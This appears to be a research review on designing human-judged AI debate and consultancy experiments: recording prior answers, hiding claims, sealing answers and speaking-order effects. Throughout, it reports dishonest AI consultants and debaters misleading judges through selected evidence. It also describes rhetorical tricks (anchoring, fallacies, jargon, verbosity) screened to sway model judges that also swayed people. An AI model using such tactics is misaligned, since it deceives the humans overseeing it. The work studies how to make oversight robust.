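Recording an answer first did not reliably protect judges from being misled. About half of the judges who had recorded the right answer gave it up when the consultant argued for the wrong one. Across all sessions, judges finished on the consultant's side 73% of the time, although its claim was right in only 49%. Rahman and colleagues write that disagreement with the consultant often triggered resistance, but in their data, judges who disagreed at first switched to the consultant's answer in 60% of sessions.

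Debate led to fewer of these reversals. Among mainstream judges who began with the right answer, about 87% still had it after a debate, compared with 64% after a consultancy. Judges were also better calibrated in debate, with an average squared error of 0.231, compared with 0.335 in consultancy. A judge who always reported 50% would have an error of 0.25, which is lower than the consultancy average.

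In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) used a newer model, Claude Opus 4.5, to argue about less familiar topics. In one question, judges decided whether the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s or funded research into them and then lost interest. About half of the judges began with a false general belief about their topic, for example that nobody has ever built a reliable supersonic aircraft. Each judge chose a statement, gave a confidence rating, read the debate and chose again.

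Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6% (p = 0.028). In consultancy, accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that chance could easily explain. These percentages imply that 38 of 92 debate judges were right before the debate and 53 after it, and that 41 of 80 consultancy judges were right before the consultancy and 39 after it.

The debate judges' low starting point probably exaggerates the gain. If they had discarded their first answers and flipped a coin, their accuracy would have risen by almost 9 points on average. With only 92 judges, the final 57.6% is not clearly better than guessing or the 48.8% in consultancy.

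Two other groups in the same experiment provide better evidence. They read debates and answered again before discussing the question with other people or with AI models. Between those two answers, accuracy rose from 52.0% to 63.0% in one group and from 50.5% to 54.3% in the other. Across these groups and the original debate judges, about 324 people in all, accuracy rose from 48.5% to 58.6%. Guessing would be very unlikely to produce that final figure. Debate does seem to have helped these judges, though by closer to 10 points than 16.

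### Why these gains can't be credited to recording

Every judge in both experiments recorded a first answer, so the results don't show how judges would have done without recording one. Recording might have made them more careful, more stubborn or neither. Comparing debate with consultancy can't isolate its effect, because judges recorded an answer in both. Recording could even help in one format and harm in the other. In debate, a judge might use an opponent's arguments to test the recorded answer, which isn't possible in consultancy because there is no opponent.

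Comparing separate experiments can't isolate the effect of having judges record their own answer first. Debate led consultancy by 10 points both in the 2023 experiment, where judges recorded a prior credence, and in the 2024 one, where they did not. But the two experiments had different questions, judges and debaters, which could have hidden an effect of recording.

A direct test would ask a randomly chosen half of the judges to record a first answer and let the others go straight to the arguments. Researchers could then compare the two groups' final accuracy and how often each accepted right and wrong claims. They could not compare how far judges' answers shifted, because one group would have no recorded first answer.

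### Commitment, empty guesses and visible opinions

The most obvious drawback of having judges record an answer first is that they may defend it. Defending it helps only if it is better than the answer they would otherwise adopt. In a hidden-passage task, first answers are right about half the time, so judges who stick to them keep about as many wrong answers as right ones and respond less to the quotes from the passage.

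How firmly people hold to their first answer seems to vary a lot. The radiologists rarely gave way when they disagreed with the AI, whereas the COVID-19 judges adopted the consultant's answer in 60% of disagreements. The radiologists were experts who had examined the image themselves, and the AI gave them a label and a confidence figure. The COVID-19 judges were laypeople who faced three rounds of argument with citations. A judge in a text debate is more like the COVID-19 judges, so being too easily persuaded by a consultant may be a bigger danger than holding too stubbornly to a first answer.

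A first answer can also become an anchor when the judge had no basis for it. Someone who has to choose between A and B before reading anything may pick A at random, then read the line about the forty crates as confirmation. None of these experiments isolated that effect. The available evidence suggests that judges give up an answer more easily when they have little confidence in it. In the COVID-19 consultancies, judges who began with the right answer and low confidence abandoned it 41% of the time, compared with 27% for those who began with the right answer and high confidence. Carro and colleagues found that less confident judges gained about 4 points more from debate, but the difference was not statistically significant.

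Letting debaters see the judge's opinion creates another problem. In the 2023 experiment, judges updated their probabilities after every round. A debater who saw a judge move to 70% for A would know which side was behind and which arguments had worked. An honest debater could use this to find and correct a misunderstanding, but a dishonest one could leave a misunderstanding alone if it helped their case. Both sides can use the information in a debate, whereas a dishonest consultant could adjust its story until the judge's probability rose, with no opponent to object.

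It is easy to keep the judge's opinion from the debaters when they write everything in advance. Carro and colleagues recorded judges' beliefs without disclosing them to the debaters. In a live session, the software can hide the judge's recorded opinion, but the judge's questions may still reveal it. If a judge asks "Where does it say that the crew survived?", the debaters can probably infer what the judge doubts.

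### What to record, and when

Hiding the judge's first answer from the debaters would at least avoid helping them. Hiding it from the judge afterward might also reduce commitment to it, since a judge who can still see the number may defend it or adjust it only slightly. But none of these experiments compared private and visible records. The pathologists weren't tied to their earlier estimates, but that is weak evidence at best, because two weeks had passed and a debate judge usually finishes within the hour.

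Recording a probability has a clearer advantage over recording a choice, because judges with no idea can enter 50%. In the 2023 debates, nearly all of them entered something close to that. A forced choice would have made them pick A or B before they had any reason to prefer either. A probability also shows when a judge loses most of their confidence without switching sides, for example by falling from 90% to 55% for the right answer.

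Asking for a choice plus a confidence rating, as Rahman and colleagues and Carro and colleagues did, is a compromise, but the rating may not work as a probability. Rahman and colleagues put judges with ratings below 40 out of 100 in their lowest-confidence group. On a true-or-false question, someone who thinks their answer has less than a 50% chance of being right should choose the other one, so these judges were apparently using the scale to express how sure they felt. The form should ask directly for the chance that A is correct. Even then, a default value can make the responses hard to interpret. Fogliato and colleagues' sliders started at 0%, and about three-quarters of the responses stayed there, so the researchers could not tell firm judgments from untouched sliders.

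When judges record their answer probably matters more than how they record it. People in the advice experiments gave their first answers after seeing the evidence but before seeing the advice, so those results apply best to judges who record an opinion after reading the quotes but before seeing the proposed answer.

*First Impressions* (Wang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence from online shopping. The researchers asked 278 people to rate four products, such as a camera and a dog leash, as possible purchases for a friend. Everyone rated each product after reading its description, then again after each of two further sources: customer reviews and an AI summary presented as describing what customers said. The researchers randomized which source came first and altered some summaries to contradict the reviews.

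The AI summary had more influence when people read it before the reviews, while the reviews had about the same influence in either position. People rated the reviews as more helpful than the summary even when the summary had influenced them more, so they may not have noticed its effect. A summary differs somewhat from a claimed answer because it contains some evidence, but the result suggests that a judge who has already read the quotes and recorded an opinion would give less weight to an AI's interpretation of them.

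The shopping experiment can't show whether recording a rating first helped reduce the summary's influence. Everyone gave a rating at every stage, so the summary may have had less influence only because people had already read the reviews. Wang and colleagues also had no correct answers to compare the ratings with, so the experiment doesn't show whether people who resisted the summary made better or worse decisions.

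Recording the judge's answer between the evidence and the claim also lets researchers separate the effects of the two, which a single before-and-after comparison mixes together. Suppose a judge in an assigned consultancy starts at 50% for A, falls to 40% after reading the quotes, and rises to 65% on learning that the consultant argues for A. The quotes multiplied the odds on A by two-thirds, and the claim multiplied them by about 2.8. The rise would almost certainly be a mistake, because the experimenter chose the consultant's side at random.

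In open consultancy, the same rise could be reasonable. If a consultant is right three times in four and its errors are unrelated to the quotes, the judge should multiply the odds on its answer by 3. The experimenter can use the middle record to compare the judge's actual change with that figure, but getting this record requires showing the judge quotes without revealing which answer they are meant to support.

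## Hiding the claimed answer from the judge

To find out how much weight a judge gives the quotes alone, an experimenter has to hide the claimed answer while the judge reads them. This is worth trying because laboratory work has found that knowing an answer changes how people read evidence.

The strictest arrangement hides the claim for the whole session. A staged arrangement hides it only until the judge has read the evidence, then reveals it along with the arguments.

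In the mildest arrangement, the judge reads a full case for A and a full case for B but doesn't know which answer the supervised system would have given if asked directly. Assigned debates already work this way, because the experimenter sets the sides. In open debate, a judge who knew the system's choice could lean toward it before reading either case. Recchia and colleagues' preliminary experiment with GPT-3.5 came close to this arrangement.

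### The 2018 judge that saw only pixels

The first debate experiment hid the claims completely from the judge, although that judge was a small neural network rather than a person. Irving and colleagues used MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Two programs saw the whole image, and each named a digit, one truthfully and one falsely. They took turns revealing single pixels until the judge had six. The judge, which had been trained to recognize digits from six random pixels, received only the pixels and their positions. Afterwards, the software checked which of the two named digits the judge rated higher.

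In an example from Irving and colleagues, the image is a 5 and the liar has claimed it is a 6. The liar reveals pixels along the curve at the bottom, which could belong to either digit. The honest debater reveals pixels in the top right corner, where most 6s have none, and the judge picks 5.

With six random pixels, the network was right 59.4% of the time. When the debaters chose the pixels, the honest one won on 88.9% of images. Irving and colleagues set a strict standard for this, counting an image as a win for the liar if any of the nine possible lies succeeded. With four pixels, accuracy rose from 48.2% when the pixels were random to 85.2% when the debaters chose them.

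In a second version, the liar did not have to name a digit in advance and won if the judge picked any wrong one. The honest debater's win rate fell to 74.4% with six pixels and 59.7% with four. When the liar has named 6, the honest debater only needs pixels that rule out a 6, but when the liar hasn't named a digit, the same few pixels have to rule out all nine wrong ones. The judge network received only pixels in both versions, so the liar's commitment to a claim helped the honest debater even though the judge never saw the claim.

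### Networks trained with and without the claim

In August 2026, a follow-up experiment compared judge networks that saw the claim with ones that didn't. The researchers divided each image into 36 squares and let the judge see four. A program called the proposer named a digit and revealed squares to support it. In consultancy, the proposer chose all four. In the main form of debate, it chose two, and then an opponent chose the other two.

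The 2018 judge had learned from random pixels, as if nobody had selected them. The 2026 judges instead trained on the games themselves, so they could learn how far to trust squares that an interested party had picked. The researchers tried three scoring rules for debate:

- Critic-only: the opponent has no answer of its own and tries to lower the judge's probability for the proposer's digit.
- Symmetric: the opponent also names a digit, after learning the proposer's but before anyone reveals a square. The proposer's score is the judge's probability for its digit minus the probability for the opponent's digit.
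- Opponent-last: the score is the same subtraction, but the opponent names its digit only after all four squares are visible.

Judge accuracy is how often the judge's top choice is the true digit, and selection accuracy is how often the proposer names the true digit. Selection accuracy matters most if debate is a training method, because people would later use the trained system's answers without holding a debate.

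| MNIST, two squares each in debate | Judge accuracy, claim hidden | Judge accuracy, claim shown | Selection accuracy, claim hidden | Selection accuracy, claim shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 95.8% | 94.4% | – | 94.4% |
| Critic-only debate | 92.3% | 93.3% | 92.6% | 93.4% |
| Symmetric debate | 58.4% | 94.0% | 93.8% | 94.0% |
| Opponent-last debate | 87.8% | 94.1% | 88.1% | 94.1% |

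Hiding the claim made little difference in consultancy or critic-only debate, but it made the judge much less accurate under the symmetric rule. Suppose the image is a 5 and the proposer claims 5. Any other digit would probably lose, so the opponent's best move is to claim 5 as well. The proposer's score is then the judge's probability for 5 minus itself, which is zero whatever squares the two sides reveal. Neither side has a reason to reveal anything useful, so the blind judge has to work from four arbitrary squares. Its accuracy was 58.4%, close to the 60.6% that a similar network achieved with random squares.

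The proposer still named the right digit 93.8% of the time under this rule, because a wrong digit would have let the opponent name the right one and win. A judge that saw both claims could adopt the answer they agreed on. The opponent-last rule mostly avoids this problem, since the proposer doesn't know which rival digit the opponent will name and needs squares that support its own. The 2018 experiment didn't have this problem, because one debater always had to lie.

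### Why the networks mostly adopted the claim

When the networks saw the claim, they learned to accept it nearly every time, so their accuracy almost exactly matched the proposer's. Yet they didn't become less accurate. The proposer's goal was a high score from the judge, so it named whichever digit the judge would rate highest. The judge was trained on the true digits, which penalized it for trusting false claims that the squares could have exposed. As a result, lying didn't help the proposer on most images, and by the end of training there were few false claims left to reject.

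The researchers also trained networks on the same squares without telling them which side had revealed each one. When the claim was hidden, this lowered accuracy from 92.3% to 87.0% in critic-only debate, and from 85.2% to 73.7% when the two sides took turns revealing one square at a time. When the claim was visible, accuracy differed by only about a point. Blind judges in a text debate might therefore benefit from seeing the quotes grouped by debater, without learning what either one claims. But the networks may have used the grouping to work out the proposer's digit, which would partly defeat the purpose of hiding it.

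Hiding the claim did not stop a consultant from misleading judge networks that had trained only on random squares, not on the games. One test used a version of MNIST without the simplest statistical differences between digits. A consultant that named the digit the judge favored on average, across every possible choice of squares, was right 94.7% of the time. A consultant that searched for the most persuasive squares and named the digit they supported was right only 72.0% of the time. In debate, the figure was 93.0%. These judges never saw a claim that could bias them, and they erred because they treated hand-picked squares as a fair sample.

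These results reveal little about human bias. The networks received the claim and the squares together, so no first impression could affect how they processed later evidence. The experiment also compared showing the claim with never showing it, so it did not test whether showing it early or late makes a difference. Training on correct answers taught the networks to weight the claim roughly according to its reliability, which would have reduced any initial tendency to overweight it, but people who judge debates get far less practice and feedback.

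The small differences in the table may also mean nothing. The researchers trained one network per condition, used a slightly different design for the networks that saw the claim, and reported the comparison between hidden and visible claims only for MNIST. The drop of nearly 36 points under the symmetric rule is much too large to explain this way.

### A stage of quotes alone

Unlike a pixel from an image of a digit, an argument usually reveals which answer a debater is defending. Irving and colleagues also built a game for people, in which two debaters describe a hidden photograph of a cat or a dog. One says, "The center of this small rectangle is the cat's green eye." Removing the claim that the animal is a cat would remove the argument too.

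Even very limited messages can reveal the claimed answer. Another part of the 2026 experiment used pictures of clothing, animals and vehicles instead of digits. The players labeled each square they revealed with a symbol that had two possible values and no fixed meaning. In debates, 70% to 87% of the information in the proposer's symbols was about the category it had claimed, and less than 2% was additional information about the true category. The judges could already see the claim, so the symbols were mostly redundant, and accuracy hardly changed.

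Blinding a judge in a text debate therefore requires a stage where the judge sees only quotes or other raw evidence. Michael and colleagues' software already listed all the quotes in story order beside the transcript, so it could show that list before the transcript. Khan and colleagues found that GPT-4-Turbo judged better from quotes alone than from quotes with arguments, which gives some reason to expect that a judge can work from quotes alone at this stage.

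Suppose two debaters argue about why the captain of the supply ship turned back. Before the judge arrives, each picks its quotes and writes an opening argument. The software shows the judge the question, the two answers and three lines from the story, without saying who chose them:

- "The station had not answered since Tuesday."
- "Forty crates, and nobody left to sign for them."
- "She asked the mate what the lot would fetch."

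Answer A is that the captain believes the crew is dead, and answer B is that she means to sell the cargo. The judge thinks the first line is twice as likely if A is right, the second is equally likely under either answer, and the third is three times as likely if B is right. Starting from even odds, the odds on A are 2 × 1 × 1/3 = 2/3, a probability of 40%. The judge records the ratings and the result.

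The software then reveals that A's advocate chose the first two lines and B's advocate chose the third. Suppose the judge now decides that the line about the crates is twice as likely under A. The odds of A double to 4/3 and its probability rises to 57%, so the judge switches from B to A without having read anything new from the story. The judge may have learned something from who chose the lines, but if these were the two best lines A's advocate could find, that should lower the probability of A.

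Next, the judge reads the arguments. A's advocate quotes the sentence after the one about the crates, in which the captain crosses the doctor's name off a list. This new evidence gives the judge a good reason to rate the line about the crates differently. In an answer-first session, the judge might have reached the same final probability, but nobody could have told how much of it came from the label and how much from the list.

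The claimed answer is harder to hide in consultancy, because one side chooses every quote. If all three lines are about a silent station, the judge will guess that the consultant argues for A. A judge who doesn't guess may do worse. Suppose nearly every story contains three lines that each favor A by 2 to 1, and three that each favor B by the same amount. If a consultant for A shows its three, a judge who starts at even odds and treats them as a fair sample will reach odds of 8 to 1 for A, or 89%. The consultant could have found three equally strong lines for B, so the judge should stay at 50%. The untrained image judges also made the error of treating selected evidence as a fair sample. The judge needs to know that a single advocate chose all the quotes, even though this makes the claim easier to guess.

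### Forensic examiners and the suspect's fingerprint

Forensic scientists have a similar problem. When an examiner compares a smudged fingerprint from a crime scene with a clear print from a suspect, the clear print can influence which details the examiner sees in the smudge. Dror, Thompson and colleagues (2015), in *Context Management Toolbox*, proposed a procedure called linear sequential unmasking. Before seeing the suspect's print, the examiner analyzes the crime-scene print, documents its features and records their confidence in the analysis.

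An earlier version of the method let examiners revise their first analysis freely, as long as they documented the changes. Dror and colleagues wanted limits, because documenting a biased change doesn't prevent it. They suggested capping the number of changes, or letting examiners add features but not delete them. Another option is to let examiners revise tentative judgments fairly easily, but forbid changes to confident ones or require a second examiner to review the evidence blind first.

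The same rules could govern a debate judge's ratings of the quotes. A judge who was unsure about the crates could change their rating after reading the arguments, but one who had been certain would have to explain the change. CSAFE's *How Much Information is Too Much?* (2019) describes how forensic laboratories can also use a case manager, who knows the full context and gives the examiner only what each task requires. In a debate, software could do this job cheaply.

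*Linear Sequential Unmasking–Expanded (LSU-E)* (Dror and Kukucka, 2021) extends the method beyond fingerprints and DNA to expert decisions in general. In *Biased and Biasing* (2025), Dror recommends that jurors hear an audio recording before they read its transcript. This is probably the closest legal parallel to a debate, because a transcript shapes what jurors hear in an unclear recording, much as an argument shapes what a judge sees in an ambiguous quote.

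### What counts as biasing information

*Shifting decision thresholds can undermine the probative value and legal utility* gives a definition that helps sort out what a judge should know while weighing quotes. Let E be the evidence, H a hypothesis and C some information about the context. C is task-relevant if, for at least one of the competing hypotheses,

P(E | H) ≠ P(E | H, C)

Task-relevant information changes how likely the evidence would be under each hypothesis. For a fingerprint examiner, it is relevant that a print came from a curved surface, because the curve may have altered the pattern. Information is task-irrelevant if it leaves these probabilities unchanged and only makes one hypothesis seem more likely before the examiner looks at the evidence. A suspect's confession is usually task-irrelevant because it bears on guilt but not on how the ridges of a print should look.

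In debate and consultancy, the claimed answer combines both kinds of information. Knowing that a consultant argues for A helps the judge weigh its quotes, because a consultant for B would choose different ones. The consultant's record of being right three times in four affects only how likely A is before the judge considers the quotes. A forensic examiner can leave such information to the court, but a debate judge has to give the final verdict and so should use it at some point. A staged session lets the judge weigh the quotes first and add the consultant's record afterwards.

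### Does delaying information work?

There is good evidence that context affects forensic judgments. *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* describes an experiment in which fingerprint examiners changed 17% of their earlier judgments after hearing that the suspect had confessed or had an alibi. *The effects of contextual bias on face recognition decisions* cites a review by Cooper and Meterko that found confirmation bias in 29 studies across 14 forensic disciplines. But these results don't show that changing the order in which examiners see information solves the problem.

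Dror and colleagues offer weak evidence for limiting revisions. They cite an erroneous identification, reported in *Changes in latent fingerprint examiners' markup between Analysis and Comparison* (Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues, 2014), in which the examiner had substantially revised the first analysis after seeing the suspect's print. We can't learn much from one error without also knowing how often examiners made similar revisions in correct identifications.

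Two preregistered experiments on related tasks found no benefit from delay. In *Bias is persistent*, Oberlader and Verschuere (2025) asked 308 people, most with no experience of the task, to assess whether a man convicted of rape would reoffend. The participants filled in a standard risk scale based on his age and criminal record, and learned that the correct result was below-average risk. They then chose whether to follow that result in their own assessment or depart from it. Some also read details that the scale doesn't use, such as his lack of empathy for the victim.

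| When people read the extra details | Departed from the risk score |
|---|---|
| Never | 48% |
| Before using the scale | 76% |
| After using the scale | 72% |

Almost everyone who departed from the score rated the man as more dangerous. Reading the details later made little difference. With about 100 people in each group, the gap between 76% and 72% could be off by around 12 points in either direction, so a modest benefit is still possible. But delaying the details clearly worked much less well than leaving them out.

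The other experiment, *Blind to the Truth?*, had 467 people assess a statement by an alleged victim of sexual abuse. They scored it on four standard criteria and then judged whether it was credible overall. Background information about the case strongly biased the overall judgment, whether people read it before or after scoring, but did not affect the four scores even when people read it first.

This fits poorly with the theory behind a blind stage, which predicts that early information will distort the individual ratings. If debate judges behave the same way, they may rate each quote soundly in either order, and the distortion may occur when they form an overall verdict. An experimenter could check this by multiplying the recorded ratings together and comparing the result with the judge's final probability.

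Kukucka and Quigley-McBride criticized the risk experiment in a 2025 commentary. They objected that the method calls for excluding irrelevant information altogether, not showing it later, and that real assessors don't learn the correct risk score partway through. They also noted that the design couldn't reveal how people's judgments changed as information arrived. Oberlader and Verschuere reply in *Challenges and future directions in studying sequencing as a debiasing strategy* (2025) that they tested showing irrelevant details late, instead of leaving them out, because psychological assessors get little guidance on which information to use and probably often use such details. They gave everyone the correct score so that all participants would start from the same point, and they accept that future studies should follow people's reasoning more closely.

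The objection about the score matters most for a debate judge. A blind stage is supposed to protect the first reading of the evidence. Oberlader and Verschuere told everyone the correct score, which removed any mistakes people had made in that first reading, so the final judgments couldn't show whether delay had prevented such mistakes.

Their published counts suggest that it might have. Among people who had not yet read the extra details, 79% (165 of 209) filled in the scale correctly, compared with 68% (67 of 99) of those who read everything first. The difference is barely statistically significant, and Oberlader and Verschuere did not plan to test it. The second group also had more to read, so some of them may have lost track of the facts they needed.

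Neither experiment used a claim like the ones in debate. "The consultant argues for A" is not vivid or upsetting in the way a rapist's lack of empathy is. Still, both experiments give reason not to assume that information loses its influence on a verdict just because it arrives late. In assigned consultancy, where the claim is no evidence of which answer is correct, hiding it throughout might work better than delaying it.

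### What a blind judge gives up

Some forensic scientists object that context makes decisions more accurate. *Science, evidence, law, and justice* summarizes an answer from the psychologist William Thompson, who modeled how examiners decide that two prints match. If irrelevant information makes an examiner accept a weaker resemblance, the risk of convicting an innocent person can rise sharply.

The objection is stronger in open consultancy, because the consultant's claim is real evidence. If the quotes leave a judge at 40% for A, and a consultant who is right three times in four claims A, the judge's estimate should rise to 67%, provided the consultant's mistakes are unrelated to these quotes. A judge who never hears the claim will pick B, which is the less likely answer once the claim is counted.

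A staged session avoids this loss, but the judge may still not know what to look for in the blind stage. The line about the crates means something different if an earlier chapter mentions that they hold medicine for the station's crew. A judge who hasn't read that chapter will reasonably rate the line as neutral and then need to correct the rating once an advocate explains it, which strict limits on revision would prevent.

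Quotes also can't show that something is missing from a story. If the story never mentions a buyer for the cargo, someone has to make an argument to point that out. The 2018 image debates had the same weakness. Debaters could reveal only pixels that were part of the digit, so they couldn't disprove an 8 by pointing to an empty spot where an 8 would have a stroke. The most successful lies were that a digit was an 8 or a 9.

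A judge can't question a claim before hearing it, either. In the human experiments, most consultancy errors happened because the judge failed to get the key evidence out of a dishonest consultant. A long blind stage that left less time for questions could therefore do more harm than good. But a judge can ask some questions without knowing the claim. The judge who kept asking for the words around the "advantages of changeling bodies" could have asked for them during a blind stage, if the software had supplied those words from the story.

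Hiding the answer makes the least sense when the judge could never have produced it. We can reasonably expect a judge to pick one of ten digits, or A or B, from the evidence. But Irving and colleagues give the example of a system asked for a 100-page summary of how well quantitative easing (a policy in which central banks buy bonds to support the economy) works. No judge could read the economic data and write the same 100 pages. If the answer is a computer program, the program is also the main evidence, and hiding it would leave nothing to judge. In these cases an experimenter can only use the mildest form of hiding, which is to show two reports or two programs without revealing which one the system prefers.

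A quotes-only stage is also better suited to tasks where the judge lacks facts, such as hidden-passage tasks, because quotes can supply them. A judge who can see all of a difficult mathematics problem may still not follow it, and removing the arguments would remove the help that debate is supposed to provide.

### Sealing the answers

If debaters don't have to state their answers until the blind stage is over, a dishonest debater can see which quotes have come out and then choose the lie that fits them best. To prevent this, each debater can submit its answer to the software before anyone shows a quote. The software locks the answers, shows each one to the opponent, and reveals them to the judge after the blind stage. The 2018 experiment suggests this is worth doing. With six pixels, making the liar commit in advance raised the honest debater's win rate from 74.4% to 88.9%, although the judge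 was blind in both cases.

Assigned debates don't need sealed answers, because the experimenter has already fixed the sides. In open debate, sealing can cause the same problem that made the symmetric rule fail, since two debaters who submit the same answer have no reason to show the judge anything useful. Letting the opponent choose its answer last mostly fixed this problem in the image games, but it also restores some of the freedom that sealing is meant to remove. When a question has only two possible answers, the experimenter can use Kenton and colleagues' version of open debate, in which the opponent must defend whichever answer the first debater did not choose, so both answers are fixed as soon as the first debater submits one.

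## Which side speaks first, and what randomizing order achieves

The order in which a judge reads the two cases can affect the verdict, even if every judge learns the claims at the same point. Psychologists call it primacy when earlier material influences a judgment more, and recency when later material does.

### How early and late arguments compete

Robin Hogarth and Hillel Einhorn tried to predict which of the two would occur in *Order effects in belief updating* (1992). In their belief-adjustment model, a person holds a belief between 0 and 1 and adjusts it for each new item:

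new belief = old belief + w × strength of the item

The strength of an item of evidence runs from −1 (strongly against) to 1 (strongly in favor). Its weight w is proportional to the old belief if the item is against, and to the distance between the old belief and 1 if the item is in favor. The same opposing item therefore lowers a confident person's belief by more than a doubtful person's.

Suppose the judge in the supply ship debate starts at 50% for A, then reads a quote for A with a strength of 0.4 and a quote for B with a strength of −0.4. For simplicity, let w exactly equal the old belief or the distance left to 1.

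| Order of quotes | After one quote | After both |
|---|---|---|
| For A, then for B | 70% | 42% |
| For B, then for A | 30% | 58% |

Under Bayes' rule, equally strong opposing quotes would leave the judge at 50% in either order. In the model, the side that comes last gains 8 points.

Hogarth and Einhorn predicted this recency effect for people who state a belief after every item. They expected primacy from people who judge only once, at the end of a short series of simple items. These people would anchor on the first item and adjust for all the others in one step, usually by too little. If the items are complicated, though, people may update after each one without being asked, which would again produce recency.

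Among the main debate experiments, Michael and colleagues had judges enter a probability after every round, while Khan and colleagues had them give one at the end. If the model is right, judges of the same transcript could favor the last speaker when they report after every round and the opening speaker when they report at the end.

### Detective debates with altered arguments

Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, tested whether a debater can win votes through presentation alone, and their experiment also provides evidence on speaking order. They used four short detective stories with known solutions. In each debate, one AI debater accused the real culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. The judges read the debate but not the story.

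Each side spoke three times. It recounted facts that suited its case without accusing anyone, then made its accusation, then rebutted the other side's. For each story, the researchers produced one ordinary debate and 16 versions in which they altered one side's accusation and rebuttal, for 68 debates in total. They used four kinds of alteration:

- anchoring: the debater presents one reason as the starting point and returns to it in the rebuttal
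- fallacies: the debater uses faulty reasoning, such as a false choice between two options
- jargon: the debater describes ordinary facts in legal or forensic-sounding terms
- verbosity: the debater adds another supporting reason and the facts behind it

The researchers recruited 400 people online and excluded 31, nearly all for reading too fast. Each of the remaining 369 judged one debate and earned a 50-cent bonus if they picked the side that accused the real culprit.

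| Alteration | Shift toward the altered side (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| All four together | 8.6 | 2.9 to 14.2 |
| Anchoring | 9.2 | −2.4 to 20.4 |
| Fallacies | 7.1 | −3.9 to 18.0 |
| Jargon | 7.2 | −3.9 to 17.8 |
| Verbosity | 11.1 | −0.8 to 22.3 |

The combined effect is statistically significant (p = 0.002), with the altered side winning about 59% of the time. The interval for each single alteration includes zero, so the experiment doesn't establish that any one of them works. Verbosity had the largest estimated effect, but it also gave the judge more evidence, and a judge who responds to another relevant reason isn't necessarily making a mistake.

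The 8.6 points come from comparing debates in which the researchers altered one side's case with debates in which they altered the other's. In unaltered debates, the side that spoke first won 71% of the time. It won 67% of the time when the researchers altered its own case and 50% when they altered its opponent's. So the alterations seem to have helped only the side that spoke second. But only 72 people judged unaltered debates, so the 71% could be off by about 10 points.

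Liu and colleagues also screened the debates before any person saw them. Six language models judged each altered debate and its unaltered counterpart, and the researchers kept the altered version only if at least one model switched to the altered side and none switched away from it. Otherwise they generated a new version. The result therefore applies to alterations that had already worked on at least one model, and typical jargon or repetition would probably have less effect. But training could select habits in a similar way, if a debater keeps whichever ones win over a model judge. In this experiment, habits selected that way also worked on people.

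The anchoring result provides little evidence about whether judges should learn the claimed answer early or late. The alteration affected how a debater arranged its argument after both sides had laid out their facts, but not when the judge learned whom each side accused.

### Speaking first, or having the easier story

Judges were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the real culprit spoke first and 41% of the time when it spoke second. In the unaltered debates, the figures were 75% and 32%. If speaking order caused these gaps, it affected judges' accuracy more than any of the rhetoric did.

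However, the culprit's accuser always spoke first in two of the stories and always second in the other two. Comparing 63% with 41% therefore also means comparing two pairs of stories.

Liu and colleagues write that balancing the order this way let them estimate its effect without confounding. Balancing ensures that speaking first is not a clue to who is right, but it can't make the two pairs of stories equally difficult. They report p < 0.001 by treating the 369 judges as independent evidence about order, although order varied only across four stories. If order had no effect, the two easiest stories would still both be in the culprit-first pair one time in six.

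Other figures in the paper roughly indicate how hard each story was. The stories come from a website where readers vote on who is guilty, and the six screening models also judged the unaltered debates.

| Story | Culprit's accuser spoke | Judges right | Readers' guilty votes for the culprit | Models right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Our Quarterback Is Missing* | First | 72% | 84% | 3 of 6 |
| *The Diamond Necklace* | First | 66% | 53% | 2 of 6 |
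| *The Mystery of the Leprechaun's Trophy* | Second | 51% | 86% | 5 of 6 |
| *The Missing Briefcase* | Second | 29% | 58% | 3 of 6 |

The judges' figures cover the 242 people whose written explanations the researchers analyzed. The readers' figures count only the guilty votes for the two suspects in the debate.

The culprit-second stories were no harder than the others by either measure. Readers gave the culprit an average of 72% of the votes in those stories and 68% in the culprit-first pair. The models were right in 8 of the 12 culprit-second debates and 5 of the 12 culprit-first ones. This makes a real advantage for the first speaker more plausible but doesn't establish it, because the readers had the whole story and the judges had only what the debaters chose to tell them. The debaters may have presented a strong case weakly.

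The researchers could have avoided the problem by showing each debate in both orders. Their prompts told each side to make its accusation without answering the other, and each rebuttal responded to a fixed summary of the opponent's accusation. Neither side's text depended on who went first, so reversing the display would have required only more judges. The 8.6-point result doesn't have this weakness because the researchers balanced the alterations within every story.

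### An advantage for the second speaker

Model judges have shown the opposite bias. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) staged debates between four language models on 145 questions with no agreed answer, most of them moral dilemmas. In one dilemma, a scientist must decide whether to continue a project that the military is likely to use for mass destruction. Claude 3.5 Haiku, a weaker model, judged every debate.

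Each pair of models held 290 sequential debates, in which the second speaker read the first speaker's argument before replying. A judge with no preference for either speaking position would pick the second speaker about 145 times, and rarely more than 162. In five of the six pairings, the second speaker won far more often than chance would explain. The exception was the mismatched pairing of GPT-o3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, in which GPT-o3 won about three-quarters of the debates.

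This advantage came from more than recency, because the second speaker could attack an argument the judge had just read, and in the final round nobody could answer the attack. Human judges might also favor the second speaker under these conditions, even if they naturally prefer whichever case comes first. In the detective debates, by contrast, speaking second brought no extra information.

How the debaters got their positions may also have contributed. The first speaker chose which position to defend, leaving the other to the second speaker. Before choosing, the first speaker read a description of a judge whose views conflicted with its own beliefs, and the models tended to pick the position that such a judge would like. The real judge had no such views. It was told to be objective, and it usually picked the same position on a given question regardless of who defended it (86% of the time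 on average). The first speaker may therefore have often chosen the less convincing position and left the better one to its opponent. The researchers also found that models argued more persuasively for positions they already held, which would add to the second speaker's advantage.

So the experiment can't show how much of the tilt came from order. Since the questions had no right answers, it also can't show whether the tilt made the judge less accurate.

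### Writing at the same time, shuffling and judging twice

Experimenters have three common remedies for order effects, and each fixes a different part of the problem.

| Remedy | What it removes | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Debaters write simultaneously | The chance to read an opponent's argument before writing one's own | The judge still reads one case first |
| Software picks the order at random | Any average advantage for one side | A single verdict can still depend on the order |
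| Judges see the debate in both orders | The same average advantage, debate by debate | The cost of a second verdict, and what to do when the two conflict |

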